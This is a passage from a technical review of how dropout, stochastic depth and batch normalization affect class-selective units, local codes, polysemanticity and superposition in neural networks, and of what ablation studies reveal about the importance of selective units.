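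| Network | Clarity without dropout (%) | Clarity with dropout (%) | Redundancy without dropout (%) | Redundancy with dropout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 41.8 | 47.1 | 81.6 | 85.1 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalization | 35.5 | 39.6 | 79.1 | 81.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 88.9 | 89.6 |

In both versions of VGG-13, dropout made units clearer and more alike. Dreyer and colleagues also describe them as more class-specific. For example, one unit in the network without dropout responded to flamingo feathers and sunsets, while its closest match in the network with dropout responded only to flamingo feathers. This redundancy supports the copying argument, and the added clarity is consistent with the Network Dissection result that dropout is associated with more object detectors.

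The higher clarity seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that channel dropout made units less interpretable. The location of dropout may again matter, but Dreyer and colleagues report the dropout rate and not the layers where they applied it. Clarity also depends only on the images that activate a unit most. A unit could become clearer while responding weakly to many other classes, so clarity cannot replace the class selectivity index.

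Batch normalization had the opposite effect to dropout in VGG-13, lowering clarity from 41.8 to 35.5 percent in networks trained without dropout and from 47.1 to 39.6 percent in networks trained with it. This agrees with the older AlexNet results.

Dropout changed the two ResNets very little. Their use of batch normalization cannot fully explain this, because dropout still had an effect in the version of VGG-13 with batch normalization. Dreyer and colleagues suggest only that architectures may respond differently to dropout. They did not remove units from these networks to test reliance, and they note that two units with similar images may still have different functions.

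### Dropout in current image classifiers

Many recent image classifiers use stochastic depth, also called drop path, instead of dropping individual units. It applies to networks built from residual blocks, which add the result of a computation F to their input x. During training, stochastic depth randomly skips the computation and passes on x alone. With a keep probability of q, a common version outputs

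x + (r/q)·F(x)

where r is a random mask value, as in unit dropout, but for the whole block. The method began with very deep convolutional ResNets and later became common in vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

According to *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021), the use of stochastic depth in vision transformers began with the software library timm, and the DeiT training recipe adopted it from there. At DeiT's default rate, training became unstable beyond 18 blocks, but higher rates gave improvements up to 24 blocks. *DeiT III* (2022) accordingly sets the rate by model size when training on ImageNet. The two smallest models, with 6 and 22 million weights, use a rate of 0, and the largest, with 632 million, uses 0.5.

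By 2024, some standard training recipes did not use unit dropout. *Augmentations vs Algorithms* (2024) compares several methods for training image models without labels. Its vision transformers have a dropout rate of 0, and one of the two methods that use them adds stochastic depth at a rate of 0.1.

Recipes from 2026 continue this pattern. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) uses a stochastic depth (drop path) rate of 0.1 for a small vision transformer. *ITNet* (2026), which proposes a layer that generalizes convolution and attention, uses 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for its small, medium and large models. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses 0.3 for a model with 303 million weights and 0.4 for models with 1.1 and 6.7 billion. *Growing to See* (2026), however, uses no stochastic depth when training masked autoencoders, which learn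 by filling in hidden parts of images.

Convolutional networks still sometimes use dropout in the final classifier, but it does not always help. *Classification of SARS-CoV-2 Variants through The Epistatical Circos Plots* (2026) adds it to five convolutional networks that had already learned general image features from large datasets. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell by about 0.5 to 1.5 percent in all five, so the final models omit dropout. According to the study, dropout did not help because the earlier training already limits overfitting.

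*SpecDrop* (Wang and Lei, 2026) compares the accuracy of several dropout methods on CIFAR-100. A convolutional ResNet-110 reached 74.5 percent without any of the tested methods and 75.8 percent with stochastic depth. Two more elaborate methods that act on individual units did worse. Contextual dropout, which adapts to the input, reached 70.3 percent, and example-tied dropout, which reserves particular units for particular training examples, reached 63.7 percent. The comparison did not include ordinary dropout or plain channel dropout.

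Stochastic depth changes the penalty on single units. Suppose several residual blocks add their contributions directly to an output, and the loss is squared error. If C_B is the total contribution of block B, the same calculation as for unit dropout gives

penalty = (d/q) Σ C_B²

The stochastic depth penalty depends only on each block's total contribution, so spreading that contribution among the units inside a block does not lower the penalty, although it would under unit dropout. Stochastic depth also does not penalize units that cancel each other within a block, because it always removes them together.

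This simple model leaves out how later blocks process earlier results, but it shows why stochastic depth, which encourages sharing between blocks, need not reduce reliance on single units. *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) reports that networks trained this way are correspondingly robust to skipped layers after deployment, much as Fan and colleagues found for transformers.

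The batch normalization results may not carry over to vision transformers either, because these usually use layer normalization, which rescales all the units at one image position together instead of rescaling each unit over a batch of images. Layer normalization therefore does not re-centre a unit that has become silent for most images.

No one appears to have published a repeat of Zhou and colleagues' channel-dropout experiment on a recent convolutional network or a vision transformer. Researchers still measure selectivity in such models for other purposes. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) applies Morcos and colleagues' index to image models trained without labels. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) studies the effect of pruning by measuring how well individual units in a vision transformer separate classes.

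In their main experiment, Wang and Lei also found class-specific damage, but from removing whole branches of a network. They divided a convolutional network into 20 parallel branches and assigned one of CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories to each. When every branch had equal weight for every image, removing the assigned branch did the most damage for only 3.3 percent of categories, about what chance would give. When training gave the assigned branch more weight, the figure rose to 68.3 percent. The specialization came from using category labels to weight the branches, not from random removal.

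## Dropout and selective units in small controlled networks

Channel dropout made individual units in AlexNet harder to interpret, but dropout made the units in VGG-13 clearer. Small networks trained on artificial data allow a more controlled comparison, because the experimenter knows which patterns the data contain and can change only the dropout rate.

### Counting local codes

In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) counted local codes in networks with 500 inputs and one hidden layer. Each of ten classes had its own block of 50 inputs. An example had ones throughout its class's block and random zeros and ones in the other 450 positions. The standard dataset had 50 examples of each class, and every trained network classified all of them correctly.

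A unit counted as a local code if its activations for one class were all above or all below its activations for the other classes, with a gap of more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This criterion differs from the class selectivity index, so a local code can have a low index. For example, a unit with an activation of 0.6 for one class and 0.5 for the other nine is a local code with an index of 0.09. A unit that is silent for one class and equally active for the other nine is also a local code, with an index of 0.06.

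Gale and colleagues trained between 220 and 310 networks at each dropout rate.

| Dropout rate | Networks | Mean number of local codes | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | 18.4 | 4.6 | 8–34 |
| 0.2 | 310 | 16.1 | 4.2 | 4–29 |
| 0.5 | 260 | 20.7 | 5.0 | 7–41 |
| 0.7 | 250 | 34.5 | 8.1 | 15–57 |
| 0.9 | 250 | 73.8 | 24.5 | 0–125 |

Gale and colleagues describe this as an increase with dropout, but the mean fell when the dropout rate was 0.2. The fall is unlikely to be chance because, with so many networks, it is about six times its standard error. The fall at 0.2 and the rise at 0.5 are still small, each about half the standard deviation between networks trained in the same way. The large increases came at 0.7 and 0.9, rates that practitioners seldom use because they slow training. Even at 0.9, at least one network had no local codes.

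### Why dropout might favour local codes

Gale and colleagues argue that local codes protect a network against noise. At a dropout rate of 0.2, a code spread over the whole layer loses about a fifth of its information at every training step. A local code is intact in 80 percent of steps and lost in the other 20 percent. If the network has two local codes for the same class, both are lost in only 4 percent of steps.

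The case for duplication is stronger than the case for locality. Local and distributed codes both lose a fifth of their signal on average, and under squared error the dropout penalty is higher for a single local unit. A local code has the advantage only if losing part of the signal does nearly as much harm as losing all of it. Duplication helps either way, but the duplicated units do not have to be local.

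The counts also suggest that the networks did not rely on local codes alone. At a dropout rate of 0.9, there were about 7.4 local codes per class. If every class had that many, dropout would still remove all of a given class's local codes in 46 percent of training steps. At 0.5, with about two per class, the figure is 24 percent. Gale and colleagues did not test this reliance by removing the local codes.

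### Conditions that produce local codes

Most networks in the study used sigmoid units, whose activations follow a smooth curve between 0 and 1. ReLU units generally produced slightly more local codes, but Gale and colleagues varied the dropout rate only in the standard sigmoid network.

The output format mattered much more. In the standard network, each class had a 50-bit output pattern with half the bits set to one. When Gale and colleagues replaced these patterns with one-hot outputs, where each class has its own output unit, very few local codes appeared in the hidden layer. They suggest that a network needs only a few local codes and forms few in the hidden layer if the output layer already provides them.

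Because image classifiers normally use one-hot outputs, Gale and colleagues thought local codes were very unlikely in the last hidden layer of a deep network and more likely in the middle layers. They later studied AlexNet and found no local codes in the hidden layers they examined.

Local codes also depended on the shortcut built into the data. Gale and colleagues weakened the shortcut by changing some of the ones in each class's block to zeros. The number of local codes fell steadily as they changed more of the block, reaching about zero at around 40 percent, even though ones were still nearly twice as dense there as elsewhere. Smaller training sets produced more local codes. Real images seldom offer such a simple cue for a whole class, and even in these artificial tasks local codes usually made up less than a tenth of the hidden layer.

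### Redundancy without copies

By contrast, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) argue in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* that dropout discourages units with a single meaning and favours polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated features.

They treat the network as a noisy communication channel. Suppose each layer can carry an amount of information C and has keep probability q. Without redundancy, each layer loses a further share of the information, and about C·q^N survives after N layers. With an error-correcting code, later layers can correct the errors, so about C·q survives regardless of the number of layers. For ten layers with q = 0.8, about 11 percent of C survives without error correction and 80 percent with it.

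A layer can have error correction without duplicating units. Suppose it has to pass on two independent yes-or-no facts, A and B. It could use four units, two for each fact, or it could use three: one for A, one for B, and one that is active when exactly one of the two facts is true. If any one of the three is lost, the other two still determine both facts. The third unit is polysemantic, and using it saves the network one unit. The next layer must distinguish a dropped unit from one that means "no", so Marshall and Kirchner's proof reserves the value zero for dropped units.

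This argument concerns the best possible code, which training may not find. For evidence, Marshall and Kirchner trained an image autoencoder based on ResNet-18 at dropout rates of up to 80 percent. They measured how the variance of each layer's activations was divided among its principal components, the independent directions along which the activations vary most. Higher dropout rates generally concentrated the variance in fewer directions, a sign of redundancy.

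That measure does not depend on how the directions line up with single units. Ten identical units would concentrate the variance in one direction whether they responded only to cats or to both cats and trucks. The experiment supports the claim that dropout produces redundancy, but it does not test whether the redundant units are polysemantic.

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, provide a way to distinguish copies from other forms of protection. They use two measures of how a layer's units X₁, X₂, … carry information about a target Y:

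redundancy = Σ I(X_i; Y) / I(X; Y)

vulnerability = Σ I(X_i; Y | all other units) / I(X; Y)

Redundancy is the average number of units that can each supply a piece of information on their own. Vulnerability is the average number of units that are indispensable for obtaining that information. The values below are for the example with A and B, where Y is the pair of facts.

| Units in the layer | Redundancy | Vulnerability |
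|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 |
| A, A, B, B | 2 | 0 |
| A, B, "exactly one of A and B" | 1.5 | 0 |

The last two layers are equally safe against the loss of one unit, but the three-unit layer has less redundancy.

Gutknecht and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with five hidden layers, three of which had only five units each. In some networks, they silenced one random unit in one of the five-unit layers at every training step. This lowered that layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold and left test accuracy essentially unchanged at around 95.5 percent. Redundancy rose moderately, and only in the first of the three layers.

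In ablation tests, removing one unit from a layer trained in this way lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percent on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 percent in the standard networks. A layer can apparently become robust without many duplicate units, just as error-correcting codes can protect data without many duplicate copies. However, both the training and the test removed only one unit at a time, so the results do not show how well these layers would tolerate losing two or three of their five units.

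A different analysis of MNIST classifiers, *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025), found more concentrated codes. It reduced each hidden unit to two states, +1 for active and −1 for inactive, and searched for sets of units whose multiplied states best matched the network's output. For two units, the product is +1 when their states agree and −1 when they differ, so a good match means the output depends on their combination.

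As the dropout rate rose, these sets became smaller, and more units duplicated the information in them. Reing and colleagues describe the dropout network as much less distributed. They reason that if fewer units are present at each step, a smaller group has to contain the information the network needs.

This is closer to the duplicated local codes of Gale and colleagues than to an error-correcting code. The results may differ from those of Gutknecht and colleagues because of layer width, since five units have little room for copies of every feature that distinguishes ten digits. But smaller sets do not have to be class-selective. For example, a single unit could detect a closed loop, which would help to identify 0, 6, 8 and 9.

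### Polysemantic units and superposition

A layer can have polysemantic units without superposition, which occurs when a layer stores more features than it has units. Suppose one unit responds to the sum of features A and B, and another to their difference. Both units are polysemantic, but the layer stores only two features in two units, along directions at right angles. Adding a third feature, C, to the same two units would create superposition. The three directions could not all be at right angles, so features would interfere with one another.

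*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, treats mixed responses as insufficient evidence of superposition. Recovering more features from a layer than it has units is stronger evidence.

Polysemantic units can also arise when a network has enough units to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed that random starting weights sometimes give the same unit a head start on two features, and training then strengthens both connections. Regularization and noise in the units can each have this effect. Dropout is a form of noise, so it might make some units polysemantic in this way even if it does not make the network store more features.

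The distinction explains why Bereska and colleagues got a result that seems to contradict Marshall and Kirchner's. In the small parity networks, dropout cut the effective number of features by up to half, though one might expect more superposition if dropout spreads each feature over more units. Bereska and colleagues attributed the reduction to redundancy, which uses up capacity. For example, giving every feature four units of its own in a 16-unit layer would leave room for only four features.

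The networks had a single hidden layer and learned three parity tasks at once, with three extra input bits indicating which task to perform. Bereska and colleagues measured superposition as F/N, the effective number of features divided by the number of units. A lower F means less superposition only if F started above N; otherwise, the network just stores fewer features. F also varies with the settings of the sparse autoencoder, so comparing F across dropout rates is more reliable than any single count.

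### Toy models with known features

Direct tests of superposition use a model from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It compresses a list of features x into a smaller number of hidden units and then tries to reconstruct the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The experimenter chooses the features, so their number is known. When features are sparse (each is usually absent), the model can store more of them than it has units, because overlapping features rarely occur together.

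Dropout breaks a symmetry found in networks such as the linear ones of the equalization theorem, where rotating the hidden layer leaves the output unchanged. Because of this symmetry, nothing makes a feature align with a single unit when dropout is absent.

The blog post *dropout can create a privileged basis in the relu output model* reports that, with two hidden units and no dropout, features were equally likely to point in any direction. Low dropout rates pushed them away from the axes of the two units, so each feature used both. Above a rate of about 0.5, the features lined up with single units. This happened with sparse features, but the effect was much weaker or absent with dense ones.

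Spreading two features across two units and giving each feature its own unit both have advantages. Suppose feature A activates both units equally, while feature B activates the first positively and the second negatively. If A is present and dropout removes the second unit, half of A's signal survives, but the model cannot tell whether A or B was present because either would activate the first unit positively. If each feature has its own unit, dropout can erase a feature's whole signal but cannot cause the model to mistake it for the other feature.

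The dropout penalty on a feature's own signal favours spreading the feature across several units, while the risk of confusing it with other features favours keeping them in separate units. The post does not establish why the balance changes at a dropout rate of around 0.5. The pattern resembles the results of Gale and colleagues, in which local codes became slightly rarer at a rate of 0.2 and much more common at 0.7 and 0.9. The two results may be related, although one model reconstructs features and the other classifies patterns.

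In *Superposition and Dropout*, Pona studied the same toy model and found that dropout generally reduced superposition. With five sparse features and two hidden units, the model without dropout stored all five features, arranged as a regular pentagon, while the model with dropout stored at most opposite pairs of features. In each pair, a single unit represents one feature with positive values and the other with negative values, and the output ReLU separates them.

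Each of these features aligns with a single unit, but each unit still represents two features. This is possible because the hidden layer is linear. A hidden ReLU unit has no negative activations, so it could not represent a pair this way. Alignment in the toy model therefore does not imply that hidden units in a ReLU classifier would each respond to only one feature.

Pona proposes that dropout is more likely to disturb a feature spread over more units. If a feature uses n units, the probability that dropout keeps all of them is qⁿ, where q is the probability of keeping each one. At a dropout rate of 0.15, this is 85 percent for one unit and 44 percent for five. Like the argument for local codes, this argument treats any disturbance as harmful, however small. That assumption is more reasonable for superposition, where features already interfere and extra noise can make them hard to separate.

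The reduction in superposition came with worse reconstruction. A lower dropout rate of 0.15 gave intermediate levels of superposition and reconstruction quality. Slower learning does not explain the effect, because longer training did not close the performance gap, and a model trained without dropout and stopped at the same performance still had much more superposition.

However, when features were dense and differed in importance, dropout slightly increased superposition by leading the model to store the less important features weakly. The post on feature alignment also found some cases at low dropout rates where features had to share more.

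### Relations between output units

Dropout can also change how a network organizes its classes without changing its accuracy much. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) trained MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 50 units each, some with a dropout rate of 0.2 on both layers and some without dropout. Lässig tested whether someone given only the output weights, in shuffled order, could tell which digit each output unit represented.

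1. For every pair of output units, calculate the cosine similarity of their incoming weights. This gives a 10 × 10 table of similarities.
2. Average the tables of five networks whose digits are known, to make a reference.
3. Take a new network with its output units shuffled, try all 3,628,800 possible orderings, and choose the one whose table is closest to the reference.

This method correctly identified every output unit in the ten test networks trained with dropout, and 38 percent in networks trained without it. Guessing would give 10 percent. A decoder trained on 800 networks reached 75 percent for networks with dropout and 25 percent for those without. The classifiers had almost the same accuracy in both groups.

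Dropout thus made the relations between classes more consistent from one training run to the next. For example, if the weights for 4 and 9 resemble each other in one network trained with dropout, they are more likely to resemble each other to the same degree in another. The effect reversed at the input, where Lässig used the first-layer weights to predict a pixel's distance from the centre of the image. The predictions explained 84 percent of the variance without dropout and 70 percent with it. The cause of the reversal is unclear.

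The result shows that two networks with equal accuracy can differ greatly inside, so equal accuracy is no evidence that dropout left a network's internal organization unchanged. It doesn't show whether hidden units are selective, because rotating the last hidden layer along with its outgoing weights could turn class-specific hidden units into mixtures without changing any of the similarities between output units.

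### Sorting the results

The studies disagree less than their descriptions suggest, because they counted different things at different dropout rates.

| Study | What it counted | Where dropout acted | Dropout rate | Result with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gale and colleagues | Units that fully separate one class | The only hidden layer | 0.2 to 0.9 | Slightly fewer at 0.2, many more from 0.7 |
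| *dropout can create a privileged basis in the relu output model* | Alignment of features with single units | Linear hidden layer | Low to above 0.5 | Less alignment at low rates, more above about 0.5 |
| Pona | Overlap between features | Linear hidden layer | 0.15 and higher | Usually less |
| Bereska and colleagues | Effective number of features | The only hidden layer | 0 to 0.9 | Fewer |
| Reing and colleagues | Units that matter jointly | Within an MNIST classifier | Several rates | Smaller sets, more copies |
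| Gutknecht and colleagues | Information lost with one unit | One five-unit layer | One unit in five | Much less |
| Marshall and Kirchner | Concentration of variance | Throughout an autoencoder | 0 to 0.8 | More concentrated |
| Lässig | Consistency of relations between classes | Both hidden layers | 0.2 | More consistent |

Only the local-code counts and the alignment test directly measure whether information lines up with single units. In both, low dropout rates slightly reduce this correspondence and high rates increase it. The effect reverses somewhere between 0.2 and 0.7 in the local-code counts and near 0.5 in the alignment test, around the top of the range that people normally use. Any claim that dropout makes units more or less selective therefore needs to specify the rate.

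The other measures mostly concern redundancy or the number of features, neither of which determines how selective individual units are. Redundant units can be highly selective, as when several units all detect cats, or have mixed selectivity, as error-correcting units do. Marshall and Kirchner's claim that dropout produces redundancy is therefore compatible with Gale and colleagues' claim that some of this redundancy consists of duplicated local codes.

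The local-code experiments apply only partly to image classifiers because the layer with dropout fed a distributed output. One-hot outputs nearly eliminated local codes without dropout. Gale and colleagues did not test high dropout rates and one-hot outputs together, so it is unknown which would have the stronger effect in the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier.

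## What ablation shows about the importance of class-selective units

Dropout may disperse class-selective units or, at high rates, produce more of them, but this matters little if a trained network can do without them. Experimenters can test whether it can by ablation, removing each unit and comparing the damage with the unit's selectivity. The early studies seemed to contradict each other, largely because they measured different kinds of damage.

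### Selectivity and overall damage

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and recorded how much the test loss rose. They calculated the Spearman correlation between that rise and the unit's class selectivity index. A value near 1 would mean the most selective units are also the most important.

In an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 128 units, the correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing a selective feature map tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, selective feature maps were no more important than the rest.

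Most of the negative correlation came from early layers. When Morcos and colleagues calculated it for each layer separately, later layers showed no relationship. Early layers detect simple patterns that many classes share, which may be why a map that favors one class is less useful there. Using mutual information instead of the selectivity index gave similar results.

Selectivity was also largely unrelated to the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights, which pruning researchers use to decide which filters to keep. The two were uncorrelated in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated in the CIFAR-10 network. Some units matter more than others, but selectivity was a poor predictor of a unit's importance.

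Morcos and colleagues concluded that networks may not need highly selective units, and that such units may even be harmful. The suggestion of harm goes beyond this evidence, because a negative correlation means that other units matter more, not that removing the selective units would improve the network.

They also cautioned that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for simpler features. Ukita tested one such feature, the orientation of edges, in an experiment described by Amjad and colleagues. Removing highly orientation-selective filters from shallow layers hurt classification more than removing unselective ones, while removing filters from deeper layers had little overall effect. Early layers may therefore depend on units that are selective for edge orientation rather than for class.

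### Damage to single classes

Zhou and colleagues replied that overall accuracy hides what a selective unit does. In their AlexNet trained on scenes, one conv5 unit responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

Both results can be true because each class contributes little to overall accuracy. Removing a unit that helps with only one of C equally common classes can lower overall accuracy by at most 100/C percentage points, which is 10 points with ten classes and 0.27 with the 365 scene classes. In the scene network, removing a unit that adds half a point of accuracy to every class would therefore lower overall accuracy more than removing a unit on which one class depends completely.

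Like the bed unit, more than half of the conv5 units lowered some class's accuracy by over 10 points when removed, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. A unit can be important for a class without detecting the object the class is named after. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, for example, a unit that responds to trade signs on white backgrounds mattered most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles.

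Zhou and colleagues also calculated correlations across all the units in the scene network. Ablating more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it tended to reduce accuracy more on the class each unit affected most. Ablating units with a larger L1 norm tended to cause larger drops in both.

Selectivity also helped to predict which class would be damaged most by removing a unit. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the conv5 units of three networks, using each unit's selectivity for all 365 classes, and tested it on two more networks. It predicted the most damaged class correctly for 38 percent of units, compared with about 0.3 percent for random guessing. A classifier that used the units' match with labelled visual concepts was correct for only 3 more of the 512 test units, a negligible difference.

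### The rotation control

The max class accuracy drop is biased upward because it is the largest of 365 differences, and almost any disturbance will hurt at least one class by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore needed to know how much damage removing an arbitrary direction would do.

1. Apply a random rotation to a layer's activations, so that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all the units.
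2. Set one of these coordinates to zero.
3. Apply the inverse rotation and pass the result to the next layer. Without step 2, this would restore the original activations exactly.
4. Measure the loss of accuracy in each class, and repeat for the other coordinates.

Removing real units caused larger drops in accuracy on single classes than removing random directions, both in conv5 of AlexNet and in the last group of convolutional layers of ResNet-18. Removing real units also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was very small.

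The control makes it unlikely that the class-specific damage is an artifact of picking the worst of many classes. It does not show that single units are the most important directions in the layer. Random directions mix all the units, and a chosen weighted sum, such as the direction shared by several copies of a unit, could matter more than any one unit.

### Deleting selective units from fully connected layers

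Zhou and colleagues studied convolutional layers, while Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, studied the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7. They used AlexNet and the deeper VGG-19, both trained on ImageNet. They deleted the 4,096 units in each layer one at a time and measured the change in loss on 5,000 images, the five from each category that the intact network handled best. Their selectivity index is almost the same as that of Morcos and colleagues.

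| Units compared | Correlation of selectivity with damage |
|---|---|
| MNIST network, both hidden layers (Morcos and colleagues) | 0.095 |
| CIFAR-10 network, all layers (Morcos and colleagues) | −0.428 |
| AlexNet fc6 (Kanda and colleagues) | −0.43 |
| AlexNet fc7 (Kanda and colleagues) | −0.09 |
| VGG-19 fc6 (Kanda and colleagues) | −0.32 |
| VGG-19 fc7 (Kanda and colleagues) | −0.10 |

Deleting some units lowered the overall loss, which is direct evidence that they were harmful, whereas a correlation is not. But the benefit was tiny. Deleting the selective unit that Kanda and colleagues use as an example reduced the loss by 0.051 percent. In AlexNet's fc6, only 597 units in the more selective half, about 29 percent, lowered the loss when deleted. Deleting any of the others in that half either left the loss unchanged or raised it.

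Even so, deleting one of these 597 units typically raised the loss for the category it preferred and lowered it for the rest, which agrees with the class-by-class results of Zhou and colleagues.

Kanda and colleagues then deleted many units at once and varied the proportion of selective units among those that remained. Networks left with a mixture of selective and non-selective units performed better than networks left with only one kind. Units counted as non-selective if their selectivity index was below the median, which was about 0.9 in AlexNet, so a "non-selective" unit there could still be highly selective.

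### Simpson's paradox across layers

Amjad and colleagues suspected that comparing units from different layers had distorted the earlier results. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, they removed units in order of mutual information or Kullback–Leibler selectivity.

When all the units of an MNIST network were ranked together, removing those least informative about the class first did more damage than removing units at random. By this test, more informative units seemed less important. Ranking each layer separately generally reversed the relationship. In networks with ReLU units, removing a layer's most informative or most selective units did the most damage, and removing the least informative did little.

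This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The invented figures below show how it can arise in a network with two layers of three units each.

| Layer | Selectivity | Accuracy lost on removal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 3 |

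Within each layer, more selective units always matter more, so the Spearman correlation is 1. Across all six units, it is −0.54, because units in the second layer are more selective than those in the first but matter less.

Amjad and colleagues found that mutual information rises with depth in their MNIST networks, because the second layer combines the general patterns detected by the first into class-specific ones. They also found more redundancy in the second layer. In a FashionMNIST network, removing the 50 lowest-ranked of its 100 units made almost no difference.

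The paradox was strongest in the networks trained with dropout and mild in those trained with weight decay. In the dropout networks, as in the table, most first-layer units ranked below every second-layer unit, so removing the lowest-ranked units first nearly emptied the first layer. An experimenter who ranks both layers of a dropout network together could easily conclude that its informative units are useless, when the ranking mostly reflects which layer each unit is in.

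The reversal was clearest for mutual information. With Kullback–Leibler selectivity, removing low-ranked units from the whole MNIST network did slightly less damage than random removal. One exception within layers was the second layer of the FashionMNIST network, where removing the units with the lowest Kullback–Leibler selectivity did more damage than removing units at random.

Simpson's paradox cannot explain all the negative results. Kanda and colleagues still found negative correlations when they compared units within a single layer, as did Morcos and colleagues in the early layers of their CIFAR-10 network. The number of classes may explain part of the disagreement with Kanda and colleagues, since a unit that serves one class can affect up to a tenth of the images in MNIST but only a thousandth in ImageNet. Batch normalization may also matter, since Morcos and colleagues used it by default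 in their convolutional networks, and the results of Amjad and colleagues became inconclusive when they added it. The relationship was also very weak in networks with sigmoid units.

Inactive units can make selectivity look more useful than it is. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network that Amjad and colleagues trained, only about 70 of 250 units were active. Removing those units destroyed the network's ability to classify, while removing the rest had a negligible effect. Ranking units by selectivity worked well there partly because it separated active units from inactive ones.

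### Why removing one unit at a time misleads

In the fourth layer of the same CIFAR-10 network, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the 500 units, starting with the highest-ranked, before classification failed completely. Yet 100 of those 250 units were enough for full accuracy. Removing any one of them alone would do almost no damage.

Copies can also distort how selectivity appears to relate to importance. Suppose a layer has two identical cat detectors and one broad unit that separates animals from vehicles. Deleting either cat detector alone changes nothing, while deleting the broad unit lowers accuracy for many classes. The experimenter would find that more selective units matter less, even though the network needs at least one of the detectors to recognize cats. Dropout encourages such copies, so this error is more likely in networks trained with it.

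A unit can also be important without being class-selective. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two on-off units and two classes, where the image belongs to the first class if exactly one unit is active and to the second otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, each unit is active equally often for both classes, so its selectivity and its mutual information with the class are zero. Together the two units identify the class perfectly, but if either is removed, accuracy falls to chance.

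In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested for redundancy by removing units in pairs. Their MNIST network had an accuracy of 94.6 percent and hidden layers of only 20 and 10 units. With so few units, removing one from the first layer could do great damage.

| Unit removed | Overall accuracy lost (points) | Classes most affected |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | Digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, by more than 80 points each |
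| 3 | 25.4 | Many digits, but 5 improved by 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | Digits 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | Mainly digit 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | None strongly |

Unit 19 is the most class-specific of these. Removing it lowers overall accuracy by nearly the maximum possible for a unit that affects only one digit. The drop is almost four times as large for unit 12 because that unit affects several digits.

Removing units 12 and 19 together made the network misclassify more than half of the 6s it still recognized when either was removed alone. Each unit had been compensating for the loss of the other on 6s, although neither seemed to specialize in that digit. Meyes and colleagues found that removing some pairs did more damage than the two separate removals combined, as expected if both units hold the same information.

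*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small transformers trained to sort sequences. Removing a single component of one type lowered accuracy by 3.1 percent on average, while removing all components of that type together lowered it by 43.8 percent, about 14 times as much.

The role of class-specific information became much clearer when Zhou and colleagues removed units in groups from their scene network. For each class, they repeatedly removed the conv5 unit whose loss reduced accuracy on that class most. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Ten units are only 4 percent of the layer, and removing ten at random had a negligible effect. Recognition of a class can therefore depend on a few units. But Zhou and colleagues chose these units by how much their removal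 reduced accuracy, so the result does not by itself show that the units were highly selective.

A trained network may also rely on a unit and still be able to learn to work without it. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from one of the two most important layers of a VGG-19 network, then trained the network further. After one pass through the training images, its top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class was among the five highest-ranked) was within 1 percentage point of the original. After repeated removals had eliminated about 80 percent of the filters in such a layer, further training still brought accuracy to within 4 points of the original.

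### What a selectivity score leaves out

A unit's effect on the output depends on how strongly it is active and on its outgoing weights, but the selectivity index includes neither. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by ten doesn't change the index. A unit with a mean activation of 0.02 for cats and 0 for everything else scores 1, while a unit with a mean of 10 for cats and 5 for everything else scores only 0.33. If their outgoing weights are equal, the second unit contributes 500 times as much on average when the input is a cat.

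Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, took units' activity into account. They studied AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For a given class, they sorted each layer's units into a grid of 16 equal-sized groups, based on the difference between a unit's mean activation for that class and for other classes, and on its overall mean activation. They deleted one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the classes.

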